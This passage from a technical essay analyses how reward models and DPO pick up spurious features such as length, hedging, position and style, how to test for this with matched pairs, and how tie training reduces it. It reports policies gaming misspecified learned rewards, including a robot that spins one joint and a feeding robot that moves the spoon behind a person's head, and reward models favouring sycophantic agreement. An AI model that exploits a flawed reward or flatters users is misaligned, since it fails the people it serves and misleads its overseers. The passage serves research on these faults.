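The same result holds without the straight-line approximation. Under the full loss, the weights $\theta^{\circ}/\beta$ predict the winning probability of every pair exactly, so the average gradient there is zero. The loss is convex, so when $\Sigma$ is invertible these weights are its only minimum. This is the standard result that logistic regression recovers the right coefficients when its model of the labels is correct. For direct preference optimisation, a zero in $\theta^{\circ}/\beta$ means only that the policy gives the feature the same weight as the reference policy does.

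A small example shows the cancellation in numbers. Take one base feature and one spurious feature whose differences each have variance 1 and have correlation 0.8. Let the true weights be 1 and 0, and set $\beta$ to 1. The mean differences are then 0.5 for the base feature and 0.4 for the spurious one. Preferred responses have more of the spurious feature, but only because it accompanies the base feature. The formula gives

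$$\theta^{*} = 2\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ 0.4\end{pmatrix} = \frac{2}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}0.5-0.32\\ 0.4-0.4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Mean bias adds 2.22 to the spurious weight and leakage subtracts 2.22, so the two cancel. Raising only the spurious mean from 0.4 to 0.5 makes both weights 0.56. This modest change in the labels cuts the base weight almost in half because the two features are highly correlated and therefore hard to tell apart.

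These figures are made up to illustrate the linearised formula. If the differences were Gaussian and the labels followed weights of 1 on the base feature and 0 on the spurious one, the mean differences would be about 0.41 and 0.33. The linearised formula would then give weights of 0.83 and 0, while minimising the full loss would give 1 and 0. The approximation therefore understates the base weight but gets the spurious weight right.

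Moya and colleagues come close to this point in their appendix, where their proof allows the spurious weight to vanish if the two terms cancel exactly. They treat such a cancellation as a measure-zero coincidence, which would be reasonable if $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ could vary independently. But the labels determine $\mu$, and Bradley-Terry labels in the base features always produce the $\mu$ that makes the terms cancel. They don't mention this in the paper or its appendices, and say in the discussion only that their theory doesn't need annotators to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

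The omission matters most for the informal version of the claim. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, write that their theorems and experiments suggest DPO and RLHF make AIs care about every feature that correlates with true value in training, even with no mistaken labels and unlimited data. This is too strong as a general statement, because Bradley-Terry judges who use only the base features are a counterexample. The theorem is better read as a warning that spurious features get zero weight only when the labels and features are related in a particular way, which may not be true of real data.

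### What brings the spurious weight back

The relation fails most obviously when judges respond to the spurious feature themselves. In the example with mean differences of 0.5 and 0.5, the labels are what we would expect from judges who give both features a weight of 0.56. In this case, the model has copied the judges' preferences correctly, and the assumption that those preferences ignore the spurious feature is false. In one of the paper's simulations, annotators weigh base and spurious features directly, and the two sets of features are independent, so the spurious weight that the model learns is the annotators' own.

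A reward model can also learn to reward a spurious feature that no judge favours, if it measures the base features poorly. In the previous section's example, a grader misses some of the gaps in a proof, so length still carries information about completeness. Suppose judges respond to true quality, and the model has two measurements of it with independent errors: a base feature with error variance 1 and a spurious feature, such as length, with error variance 0.25. The best linear estimate of quality gives the spurious feature four times as much weight. More comparisons won't change this ratio, because it depends on the error variances.

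Training can reward a spurious feature even when the labels contain no errors. Suppose the better response always wins, and it leads by 1 or 3 in the base feature equally often. In both cases its lead in the spurious feature averages 1, with independent noise of variance 1. The mean differences are then 2 and 1, and the linearised formula gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33. The spurious feature helps predict the labels because its average lead, like an error-free label, depends on which response is better but not on how much better it is. With Gaussian differences, the average spurious lead would grow in proportion to the base lead, and the channels would cancel in the linearised formula even without label errors. The full loss also has no minimum when a scorer can get every pair right, because doubling that scorer's weights always lowers the loss. The final mixture of features then depends on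 when training stops and on any limit the developer puts on the weights.

Such limits matter even when the labels are ideal. In the example with true weights of 1 and 0, suppose the developer adds a common penalty on large weights to the loss, equal to one-sixteenth of the sum of squared weights. The linearised solution becomes 0.53 and 0.25. Splitting the weight between two correlated features gives a smaller sum of squares than putting it all on one, so the penalty produces a spurious weight that the labels don't support. The spurious weight remains as the dataset grows if the developer keeps the penalty fixed.

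Stopping early has a similar effect. The first training step moves the weights in proportion to the mean differences, so in the example the spurious weight starts rising four-fifths as fast as the base weight. With small steps on the linearised loss, it climbs to about 0.34 before falling back towards zero. Moya and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation whose annotators followed a Bradley-Terry model that used only the base features. The spurious weights overshot the level the formulas predicted, then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. They attribute the gap to margins too large for the linear approximation. Slow convergence would produce a similar gap. With that run's step size and $\beta$, the spurious weight in the two-feature example is still about a fifth as large as the true base weight after 15,000 steps.

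In the extreme case, the data never separate the features. The paper's reward-model example has a base feature with a true weight of 0.1 and a spurious feature that changes by exactly the same amount in every comparison. Any two weights that add to 0.1 fit the labels equally well. Gradient descent from zero gives each feature a weight of 0.05 because it updates both weights identically at every step. The theorem excludes this case because $\Sigma$ is not invertible, but a developer could easily encounter it. If every careful answer in a dataset also uses bullet points, no number of comparisons between careful and careless answers will show whether the judges cared about the bullet points.

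### What more data can fix

With a finite dataset, the spurious weight will rarely be exactly zero, even if everything else is ideal. It is as likely to be negative as positive, and its standard error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs, so more data fixes this part of the problem. In the Gaussian version of the example, the standard error is about 0.37 with 100 pairs and 0.037 with 10,000.

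Moya and colleagues make the same distinction when they analyse deployment, where features may follow a different pattern than in training. They split the loss in performance into an estimation term and a shift term. The estimation term shrinks as the dataset grows, apart from a small remainder due to the weight penalty. The shift term is the gap between the best weights for the new conditions and the weights that unlimited training data would produce. Adding more pairs doesn't change this gap, because it only brings the model closer to the latter weights.

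According to the lay summary of *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, more training data doesn't stop a model from relying on spurious features unless the structure of the supervision changes. This is true if spurious features sway the judges, the base features are poorly measured, or the penalty is fixed. But if Bradley-Terry judges use only base features available to the model, any remaining spurious weight is sampling error, which more data reduces.

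A spurious weight also does no harm while the training correlation holds. If the intended feature and the spurious one each have a weight of 0.56 and a mean difference of 0.5, the average margin in training is 0.56, slightly higher than the 0.5 that weights of 1 and 0 would give. If the spurious feature's mean difference then changes to −0.5, the average margin falls to zero, while weights of 1 and 0 would still give 0.5. A developer who compares the two models only on data like the training data would therefore choose the one that does worse after the change.

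Moya and colleagues used a small neural network to test the claim about data. Each simulated response had a hidden quality, and the labels followed a Bradley-Terry model in that quality. The network saw only a scrambled mixture of ten base features, ten spurious features and one extra spurious signal called the shortcut. They trained it on between 2,000 and 128,000 pairs, then reversed the spurious correlations and measured how often it still picked the better response. Accuracy stayed near 25%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Using 64 times as much data made no visible difference, but adding pairs of equal value to the training set did.

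The design explains much of this result. The base features are noisy measurements of quality, with noise as large as the natural spread of quality. If their errors are independent, averaging all ten leaves an error of about 0.32. The shortcut is quality multiplied by 6, plus noise of only 0.15, which amounts to an error of 0.025 in quality. A model trained to predict these labels should therefore rely almost entirely on the shortcut. The experiment is good evidence that data can't compensate for badly measured base features, but it doesn't show what happens when those features are measured accurately.

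One of the paper's linear experiments is harder to explain. Under its listed settings, the labels depend only on the base features, which the model can see. Yet when the spurious features changed sign, accuracy levelled off just below chance as the training set grew to 50,000 pairs. Moya and colleagues limited the overall size of the weights in this run, which could put some weight on the spurious features. But with Gaussian features of equal variance, that limit alone could not push accuracy below chance. The spurious features may have had a larger scale, or may have carried information about the labels that the base features lacked. By the cancellation argument, the failure should disappear with more data if the limit is removed and the features are like those in the two-feature example, which would be easy to test.

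### Causal confusion in learned rewards

Robotics researchers had met the problem earlier. They use the term "causal confusion" for a model that relies on features that accompany the outcome instead of those that determine it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the same fault in a learned reward "reward confusion". Tien, He and colleagues (2022) published the first systematic study, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used the known reward functions of three simulated robot tasks to label 52,326 pairs of movements per task, and trained a neural reward model on the labels. They then trained one robot policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

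| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models performed very well on unseen pairs, but the policies trained on them did badly. Each learned reward scored its own failing policy above the successful one, so reinforcement learning was not the cause. In the reaching task, for example, the failing policy received 45.0 and the successful one 3.4.

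In that task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the movement, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds as inputs. It had learned to reward the speed of one joint. The robot then moved that joint over a wide range of speeds, so the reward for its speed outweighed the failure to reach the target. A spurious weight that hardly affects the ranking of ordinary movements can dominate the learned reward once a policy can exaggerate the feature.

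When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs step by step, performance improved almost in proportion, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose slightly. In the two-channel theorem, the spurious feature gets weight because it improves predictions on familiar data. Here, by contrast, the model predicted better without the irrelevant inputs, so their weight looks more like a failure to find the best fit than a property of the best fit. The model had access to all the base features, and the labels came from the true reward. Under these conditions, a correctly specified linear model with unlimited data is guaranteed to give irrelevant inputs no weight, but a flexible network that has seen a limited range of movements is not.

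The feeding task failed for another reason. The right measure is the distance between the spoon and the mouth. Nearly all the training movements approached from the front, so the model could predict the labels from the signed difference in position, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the head. The robot learned to bring the spoon towards the back of the head and beyond it. This breaks the principle if distance is the base feature, because two positions at the same distance get different scores, but not if the base feature is the spoon's exact position. In that case, the model has learned the wrong function of position. More data of the same kind would help little, but a few examples with the spoon behind the head would distinguish distance from signed difference.

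Label noise and missing base features also made the learned rewards worse in these experiments, consistent with the later theory. Accuracy on unseen pairs was a poor measure of reward quality. Some reward models with more than 99% accuracy still produced bad policies, and some changes that raised validation accuracy lowered the policy's performance.

Evidence from language models is more mixed. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, 2025) compared direct preference optimisation with two other training methods on synthetic tasks in mathematics, instruction-following and answering questions from documents. The spurious feature was present at a rate of either 10% or 90%. Performance often fell at the higher rate, but not always. This is consistent with the mathematics, in which a correlation in the training data leads to a spurious weight only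 under some conditions.

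## Testing a trained reward model for violations

A developer has to measure whether a reward model rewards a spurious feature, because the answer depends on the model's labels, its inputs and how its training ended. The most direct test uses pairs of responses that match in every base feature. The principle requires both responses in a pair to receive the same reward, so the size of any margin between them is the size of the violation.

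### From matched pairs to one number

The tester first picks a feature outside the base, such as length, and collects responses that the model did not see in training. For each response, the tester writes a second version that changes the length and leaves the base features alone. A longer version of a maths solution, for example, could spell out the same steps in more words. The tester then scores both versions under the same prompt, subtracts one score from the other, and averages the squares of these margins:

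$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i^2.$$

Nobody can directly read a neural model's weights on spurious features, so *Selective Tie Learning* estimates how much the model relies on those features by taking this average over a held-out set of ties.

Suppose five pairs have margins of 0.2, −1.5, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.4. Their squares are 0.04, 2.25, 0.81, 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.65. The square root, 0.81, is in the same units as the scores.

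Squaring stops positive and negative margins from cancelling. The plain average of the five margins is −0.14, which suggests a small violation even though one pair's scores differ by 1.5. The plain average is still worth reporting because its sign shows whether the model favours or penalises length overall, provided the tester always subtracts the shorter version's score from the longer one's. In this example the violations go in both directions, so no single penalty or bonus for length would remove them.

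Five pairs are far too few to estimate the mean square precisely. The pair at −1.5 contributes more than two-thirds of the total, and the standard error is about 0.42. With margins this variable, the tester would need about 360 pairs to reduce the standard error to 0.05.

The last step is to compare the result with the model's margins on pairs in which one response is better. Here the tester should keep the signs, subtracting the worse response's score from the better one's, so that pairs the model ranks wrongly lower the average. If these margins average 1.6, the typical violation is about half as large. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a preference probability of about 0.69 for one of two responses that should each get 0.50, compared with 0.83 for a response that is better.

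Reward models use very different scales, so 0.81 means little without this comparison. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured the average gap between good and bad responses on RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models. The gap ranged from 2.8 to 20.2 across four recent models. A typical violation of 0.81 would be 29% of the smallest gap and 4% of the largest.

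The result also depends on the size of the edits. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, doubling the change in length doubles the margin and quadruples the mean square. Edits should therefore be about as large as the differences among real responses, and the tester should report their size along with the result.

The ratio can be much worse than one half. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which mentions quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66. If correctness is the base, the violation is 0.19 and the quality margin is 0.01. Liu and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem,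 so it may not be typical.

### Correlations and controlled edits

Many papers report a correlation between length and score instead of the effect of a controlled edit. A correlation pooled over prompts can be large even in a sound model, because longer answers may be better and because some prompts call for longer answers than others. Suppose three answers to a factual question have 10, 20 and 30 words and score 1, 2 and 1. Three answers to a request for a proof have 310, 320 and 330 words and score 4, 5 and 4. Within each prompt, the correlation between length and score is zero. Pooled over all six answers, it is 0.95, because the longer proof answers all score 3 points higher, a shift that depends only on the prompt.

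Measuring the correlation between length and reward within each prompt controls for differences between prompts, but it does not isolate the effect of length. Among several answers to one question, the longer ones may be more complete, so reward can correlate with length even if the model rewards only completeness. A reward for completeness can also hide a penalty for length. A controlled edit to length separates the two effects if it changes nothing else that affects the reward.

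Fein and colleagues' results show how far the three measures can disagree. They tested five reward models: an older one built on the language model DeBERTa, one from the research institute AllenAI, and three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one of which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For the controlled edit, they used school maths questions from the GSM8K dataset. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct answer averaging about 171 words, and a longer version of the correct answer averaging about 477 words. The last two columns give the percentage of questions on which the correct answer outscored the wrong one.

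| Reward model | Correlation with length, pooled (RewardBench 2) | Correlation within prompt (GSM8K) | Correct answer wins, original | Correct answer wins, lengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.297 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | 0.030 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.022 | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | −0.005 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | −0.024 | 79.3% | 67.5% |

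The pooled correlations suggest that all five models favour long answers. But the four newer models more often preferred a wrong answer after the correct one was edited to be wordy, which suggests that they penalise length. Some of the disagreement may come from the data, because RewardBench 2 covers many kinds of task and GSM8K covers only one. But the choice of measure matters even on the same responses. With 64 responses to each of 512 general prompts, the correlations for the five models averaged 0.32 in size when pooled and 0.10 within prompts. The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for best-of-N.

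The newer models penalize long answers, whereas earlier reward models preferred them. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) drew attention to the earlier preference. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) cites it among several papers which found that developers could often replace the reward model with a simple measure of surface features and lose little performance. Developers have since curated their training data to remove the preference for length. According to Fein and colleagues, this can overcorrect, so testers now need to check whether a model penalizes length as well as whether it rewards it.

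### Confidence, position, agreement and style

Hedging needs a different test because it should sometimes change the score. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct and incorrect answers. They argue that a sound model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. But correct answers beat plain wrong ones less often when hedged, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The models also usually preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged one. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 2.4% of the time. There were exceptions, such as AllenAI's model, which preferred the hedged version 63% of the time on one dataset of factual questions.

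If hedging is outside the base, each of these changes in score is a violation. If the base includes both hedging and correctness, as Fein and colleagues' ranking suggests, the models may satisfy the principle and still combine the two features badly. The mean squared margin can't detect this fault because pairs that differ in hedging no longer match in the base, so the tester has to check which response the model scores higher.

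To test the effect of position, the team moved the correct option around a list of four choices in the prompt. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU to 27.7 for DeBERTa on multiple-choice maths. The same Skywork model did worse when the prompt listed the options in running text. Its accuracy on maths differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, although the gap was zero on a mixed set of reasoning tasks. Because moving the option changes the prompt, it could shift the raw scores of all responses equally, which is harmless and doesn't affect accuracy.

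The test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, also changed the prompt. Fein and colleagues kept only questions for which a reward model gave the correct option the highest score, then added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models switched to the user's answer in 24% of cases at best (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% at worst (DeBERTa). AllenAI's model, a recent one, switched in 58%. The filter matters because a model that couldn't rank the correct option highest without the suggestion could reasonably treat it as evidence.

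The evidence on writing style is weaker. For each of ten language models, the team calculated how much more probable a response was under that model than under the others, then correlated this with the reward over 4,800 responses. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and the largest was 0.37. For all five reward models, the highest positive correlation was with the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fein and colleagues conclude that recognisable styles contaminate the rewards. But the correlations are pooled over prompts and don't control for quality, so they may partly reflect better answers in that style. Editing responses to change their style but not their content would separate the two explanations.

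### Rewrites and formatting

Many tests use rewrites that should not change which of two responses is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such rewrites to the original RewardBench, in which each prompt has a better and a worse response. Some put the text in quotation marks or added spaces around punctuation. Others added typos, paraphrased the text, or translated it into Spanish and back. One rewrite for Python code added the comment "# bad" to every line of the better program and "# good" to every line of the worse one.

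Wu and colleagues mainly compared rankings rather than scores. Putting ten quotation marks around an answer is bad style and might justify a lower score, but if both answers have them, the better one should still rank higher. All ten of the leading reward models they tested lost accuracy on the rewritten text, in many cases falling below chance. Of the seven conventional models, the one that was most accurate on the original text lost first place under 18 of the 28 rewrites.

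They also trained their own reward model in the ordinary way. Its accuracy, averaged over the rewrites, fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on easy conversations, from 70.6% to 54.1% on harder ones, from 84.6% to 75.3% on safety, and from 86.6% to 65.9% on maths and code. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by between 5 and 12 points, so other rewrites caused most of the drop.

In the original test's maths problems, every better response gave the final answer in a LaTeX box and every worse one gave it under the heading "# Answer", so a model could score 100% from the format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. If that model had relied only on the format, its accuracy would have fallen close to zero.

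Ranking tests miss violations that affect both responses equally. If rewriting two responses lowers both scores by 2, their ranking stays the same, even though each response scores differently from its equivalent rewrite. Wu and colleagues found that some rewrites changed the scores drastically but hardly affected accuracy, so they describe their accuracy results as a lower bound on the problem. Computing the mean squared margin between each response and its rewrite would detect these changes.

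*RM-Bench* tests the effect of style using 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect response written in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing correct responses in each style with incorrect responses in each style gives nine accuracies. If a reward model ignored style, each response would get the same score in all three styles, so the nine accuracies would be identical.

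Accuracy varied widely with response style in the nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested. The model with the best overall average, an earlier Skywork model, picked the correct response 89.0% of the time when it had the more elaborate style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the incorrect response was more elaborate. In that last condition, its accuracy fell to 28.4% on maths and 30.7% on code. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct showed the opposite bias. Its overall accuracy in the same three conditions was 57.5%, 67.6% and 69.4%, so it did best when the correct response was plainer.

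Some of this gap may be legitimate. Liu and colleagues made the short versions by having the language model GPT-4o summarise the detailed ones, which cut the average correct answer in the chat section from 351 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 40. Summarising removes content as well as length, so the short version should score lower if completeness is in the base. That would not justify ranking a wrong solution above a correct one. The comparison between plain and Markdown text isolates formatting better, because Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove the formatting without altering the content.

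Liu and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts the quality of policies trained on the reward models. Across four reward models and several tasks, the correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. The p-value was 0.07, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

### Traces of how the data were collected

Verhoeven and colleagues looked for spurious features by a different route, asking which preference pairs a reward model has to memorise. They trained the same small model on 25 random subsets of a dataset. Each pair appeared in 20 of the subsets and was missing from the other five. Their measure of memorisation is

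$$\mathrm{E}[P(\text{correct}) \mid \text{pair in training}] - \mathrm{E}[P(\text{correct}) \mid \text{pair held out}],$$

where $P(\text{correct})$ is the probability that the model gives to the user's actual choice. If this probability averages 0.95 with the pair in training and 0.55 without it, the memorisation score is 0.40. A high score means that the model's general habits don't predict the user's choice, so it can fit the pair only by learning it individually. The team then trained a second network to predict these scores from features of the responses and users, and estimated how much each feature contributed.

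In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, one of the strongest influences was which model had written each response. The reward models had learned to favour some models' writing over others', broadly in line with average human preferences. When a user preferred a response from a usually unpopular model, the reward model did much worse if it had not seen that pair in training. The reward model is not given the writer's identity, so it must infer it from the style. This supports Fein and colleagues' finding about style, although it too is an association, not the result of a controlled edit.

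In the second dataset, Community, a single language model wrote all the responses to a given prompt. The user's level of education was an important influence here. Reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the rest in English proficiency or choice of topic. The clearest difference was that almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators had organised to include more people with less education. The reward models seem to have memorised something about these users' prompts and preferences.

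The reward models also showed familiar shortcuts. They generalised easily to pairs in which the user preferred the longer or more compliant response, but had to memorise those in which the user preferred a short answer or a refusal. The estimates are rough because each pair was held out only five times and the second network explained only 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and 33% on Community.

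These results are a reason to build test pairs from responses the reward model has not seen. A memorised response may have an unusually high or low score that its edited version doesn't share, and the margin would then measure memorisation as well as the feature. Verhoeven and colleagues also recommend holding out whole groups of users or whole language models, because shortcuts learned in training also work on a test set with the same users and language models.

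### How a test can mislead

The most common problem is an edit that changes more than the tester intended. A paraphrase can lose a qualification, and deleting a random word, as one of Wu and colleagues' rewrites does, can remove a "not". They required some automatic rewrites to stay similar to the original on a standard numerical measure, and checked a small number by hand. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees the meaning stays the same. Fein and colleagues verified their maths answers before having a language model lengthen them. If that step introduced errors, some of the drops in score were justified.

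Accidental changes in quality inflate the mean square. Suppose the edits in the earlier example also changed quality, and that these changes alone would produce margins with a root mean square of 0.5, independently of the effect of length. Then 0.25 of the mean square of 0.65 would be legitimate, leaving 0.40, and the typical violation would be 0.63 instead of 0.81. To estimate the legitimate part, the tester can ask people to compare each response with its edited version without telling them which is which.

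An edit can also alter a second spurious feature. When a language model paraphrases a response written by a person or another model, it changes the writer's style as well as the wording, and reward models appear to be sensitive to that style. To control for this, the tester can have the same language model rewrite the response at its original length, then compare the lengthened version with that rewrite.

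Disagreement among judges affects both halves of the test. If judges split evenly between two answers to a political question, the vote is a tie even though they see a large difference between the answers, and the features behind that difference may belong in the base. In PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues found such contentious topics among the pairs on which reward models had middling accuracy, whether or not the models had trained on those pairs. A tester who treated these pairs as matched would count a legitimate difference in reward as a violation. It is safer to ask each judge whether the two responses are equally good and keep only the pairs that most judges call equal.

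Wrong labels on the quality pairs make the model look worse than it is. If the true average margin is 1.6 and judges mislabel 20% of the pairs at random, the measured average falls to 0.96. A violation of 0.81 then appears to be 84% of the average quality margin instead of 51%.

The test covers only the features that someone thought to vary. Position bias was well known in language models, but according to Fein and colleagues, nobody had studied it in reward models. A recruitment wave is harder to test because it isn't written in the response, so no edit can change it. To look for features without listing them in advance, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the difference between two responses using only a few features from a larger set, here about 4 of 32. They then had GPT-5 describe each feature in words. In PRISM, the pairs that needed the most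 memorisation often had a very short preferred response, sometimes a single word.

Testers still need to check a feature found in this way with controlled edits on several kinds of prompt. When tested for position bias, Skywork-Llama-8B showed a 24-point gap on maths but none on the mixed reasoning tasks, so a tester who used only the reasoning tasks would have missed the bias. Even a broad test set covers only the responses included in it, and a policy trained on the reward model may produce others.

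## Training on pairs of equal value

The matched pairs that reveal a violation can also help correct it. If a reward model scores long answers above equally good short ones, the developer can add such pairs to the training data with labels that favour neither length. Moya and colleagues call this tie training. The developer collects pairs of responses that are equal in value but differ in other features, tosses a coin to pick each winner, and mixes these ties with the ordinary preference data. The developer can also enter each tie twice, once with each response as the winner. Neither method changes the loss function. The developer should keep a separate set of ties for testing.

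### How a tie changes the weights

Write $m$ for the margin between the two responses in a tie. Averaged over both labels, the loss is

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big].$$

The loss on a pair of equal value is 0.69 at a margin of zero, 0.81 at a margin of 1 or −1, and 1.13 at 2 or −2, so training moves the margin towards zero. On an ordinary preference pair, a larger margin in favour of the winner always lowers the loss, so no margin minimises it.

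Suppose the model scores the longer response 2 points higher. The label that agrees with the model pushes this margin up with a force of 0.12, the probability the model assigns to the opposite label. The label that disagrees pushes it down with a force of 0.88. The average is a force of 0.38 towards zero.

*Selective Tie Learning* derives the gradient for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. In an exact tie the responses have the same base features and differ by some amount $d$ in the spurious ones. The gradient is then

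$$g_{\text{base}} = 0, \qquad g_{\text{spurious}} = \frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\,d.$$

Training on a tie does not change the base weights, because they multiply a difference of zero and so have no effect on the margin. It moves the spurious weights against the model's current preference, by an amount that grows with the margin and then levels off. This separation holds in the linear model, but in a neural network the same parameters help compute both kinds of feature, so training on a tie can disturb the base features too.

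Choosing the winner of each tie by coin toss gives the same gradient on average as entering the tie in both directions, but it adds noise. In 500 ties whose spurious differences have variance 1, the average lead of the randomly chosen winners has a standard deviation of about 0.045, which is small compared with the lead of 0.5 in the earlier example. Always naming the longer response as the winner would teach the model to reward length.

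The developer still needs ordinary preference data, because a reward model that gives every response zero fits a dataset of ties perfectly but doesn't score good answers above bad ones.

### The two-feature example with ties

In the earlier example with one base feature and one spurious feature, the differences had variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and winners led by 0.5 on average in both features. Training gave each feature a weight of 0.56. Now let a share $q$ of the training pairs be ties, and let $T$ hold the average squares and products of the feature differences in those ties. The linearised solution that Moya and colleagues derive can be rearranged as

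$$\theta^{*} = \frac{2}{\beta}\Big(\Sigma + \frac{q}{1-q}\,T\Big)^{-1}\mu.$$

If the ties are exact, the only nonzero entry of $T$ is the spurious variance. The table gives the results for $\beta = 1$. The last column is the average margin if the spurious feature's lead changes from 0.5 to −0.5 after training.

| Training data | Base weight | Spurious weight | Average margin in training | Average margin after the reversal |
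|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 30% ties, spurious variance 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 30% ties, spurious variance 4 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The base weight rises even though no tie acts on it directly. Once the ties have reduced the spurious weight, the spurious feature explains less of the ordinary preferences, and training raises the base weight to compensate. As the spurious differences grow very large, the base weight approaches 1 and the spurious weight approaches 0. Doubling the differences, which quadruples their variance, more than halves the spurious weight here without adding any pairs.

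Training on exact ties works like a penalty on the spurious weight alone. In an earlier example with ideal labels, applying the same penalty to all weights produced a spurious weight of 0.25. Exact ties would keep the correct weights of 1 and 0, because a reward with those weights already scores tied responses equally.

Moya and colleagues prove a general version for the linearised loss. Adding exact ties cannot increase the typical size of the spurious features' contribution to the margin if a technical condition holds. The condition rules out unlucky designs in which the ties strengthen the effects that produce the spurious weights. It always holds when there is only one spurious feature, because ties increase the denominator of the formula for its weight and leave the numerator unchanged.

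With several spurious features, the guarantee covers their combined contribution, not each weight. Suppose the two features in the example are headings and length, both spurious, and the ties vary only length. As before, the weight on length falls to 0.25 and the weight on headings rises to 0.80. Their mean squared contribution to the margin falls only from 1.11 to 1.02. The theorem holds, but reliance on headings has mostly replaced reliance on length. A developer who edits responses to make ties should therefore vary every suspect feature, preferably within the same set of ties.

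Ties that people find among naturally varied responses may differ in features that nobody thought to list. Training on these pairs has the advantage of reducing the weight on those features too, but the developer has to trust whoever judged the responses equal.

### Who decides that two responses are equal

Few real pairs are exactly equal. Suppose the ties in the example have small base differences with variance 0.1, unrelated to their spurious differences, which still have variance 1. The coin then gives even odds even though one response in each pair is slightly better. With 30% ties, the weights become 0.74 and 0.29 instead of 0.80 and 0.25, so a small random error changes the weights only slightly. In a linear simulation, Moya and colleagues used near-ties whose spurious variance was 50 times their base variance, and the spurious weights still fell sharply as the share of ties grew.

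Errors that depend on the spurious feature do more harm. If judges value both features equally, we would expect the model to learn weights of 0.56 and 0.56. When those judges call two responses equal, the one with more of the spurious feature must have correspondingly less of the base feature. Because the model also weights the features equally, its margin on the pair is already zero and the gradient vanishes, so adding more of these ties does not change the weights.

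More careful reviewers would help correct the original judges' mistakes, even if they share some of the bias. Suppose they value the spurious feature one-fifth as much as the base feature. If their ties make up 30% of the data and the spurious variance is again 1, the weights are 0.76 on the base feature and 0.32 on the spurious feature. Adding more ties brings the spurious weight closer to one-fifth of the base weight but not below it, because the model also learns any bias the reviewers retain.

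The error can also be in the opposite direction. In the earlier example of a grader who misses some gaps in a proof, the longer of two proofs marked equal is often slightly more complete. If its lead in completeness is one-fifth of its lead in length, 30% ties give weights of 0.81 and 0.20. With enough of these ties, the weight on length becomes negative and the model penalises long answers, as several of the newer reward models in Fein and colleagues' tests appear to do.

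A coin toss is used instead of asking a judge to pick the slightly better response because judges are most easily swayed by length when nothing else separates the responses. If two responses were equal in the base feature and differed by 1 in the spurious one, the judges in the example would choose the one with more of the spurious feature about 64% of the time. Training on their choices would leave both weights at 0.56. The coin toss removes the judges' bias from the choice of a winner, but not from the decision that the pair is a tie.

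With an edit, judges don't have to make that decision. If the developer changes only the number of bullet points, the content stays the same. Moya and colleagues suggest such edits when the developer knows the spurious feature or can list some candidates. Otherwise, they suggest neutral pairs built from responses to other prompts. These responses usually differ in their base features too, so the result about exact ties doesn't cover such pairs. Moya and colleagues describe constructing ties automatically as an open problem.

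### The hotel experiment

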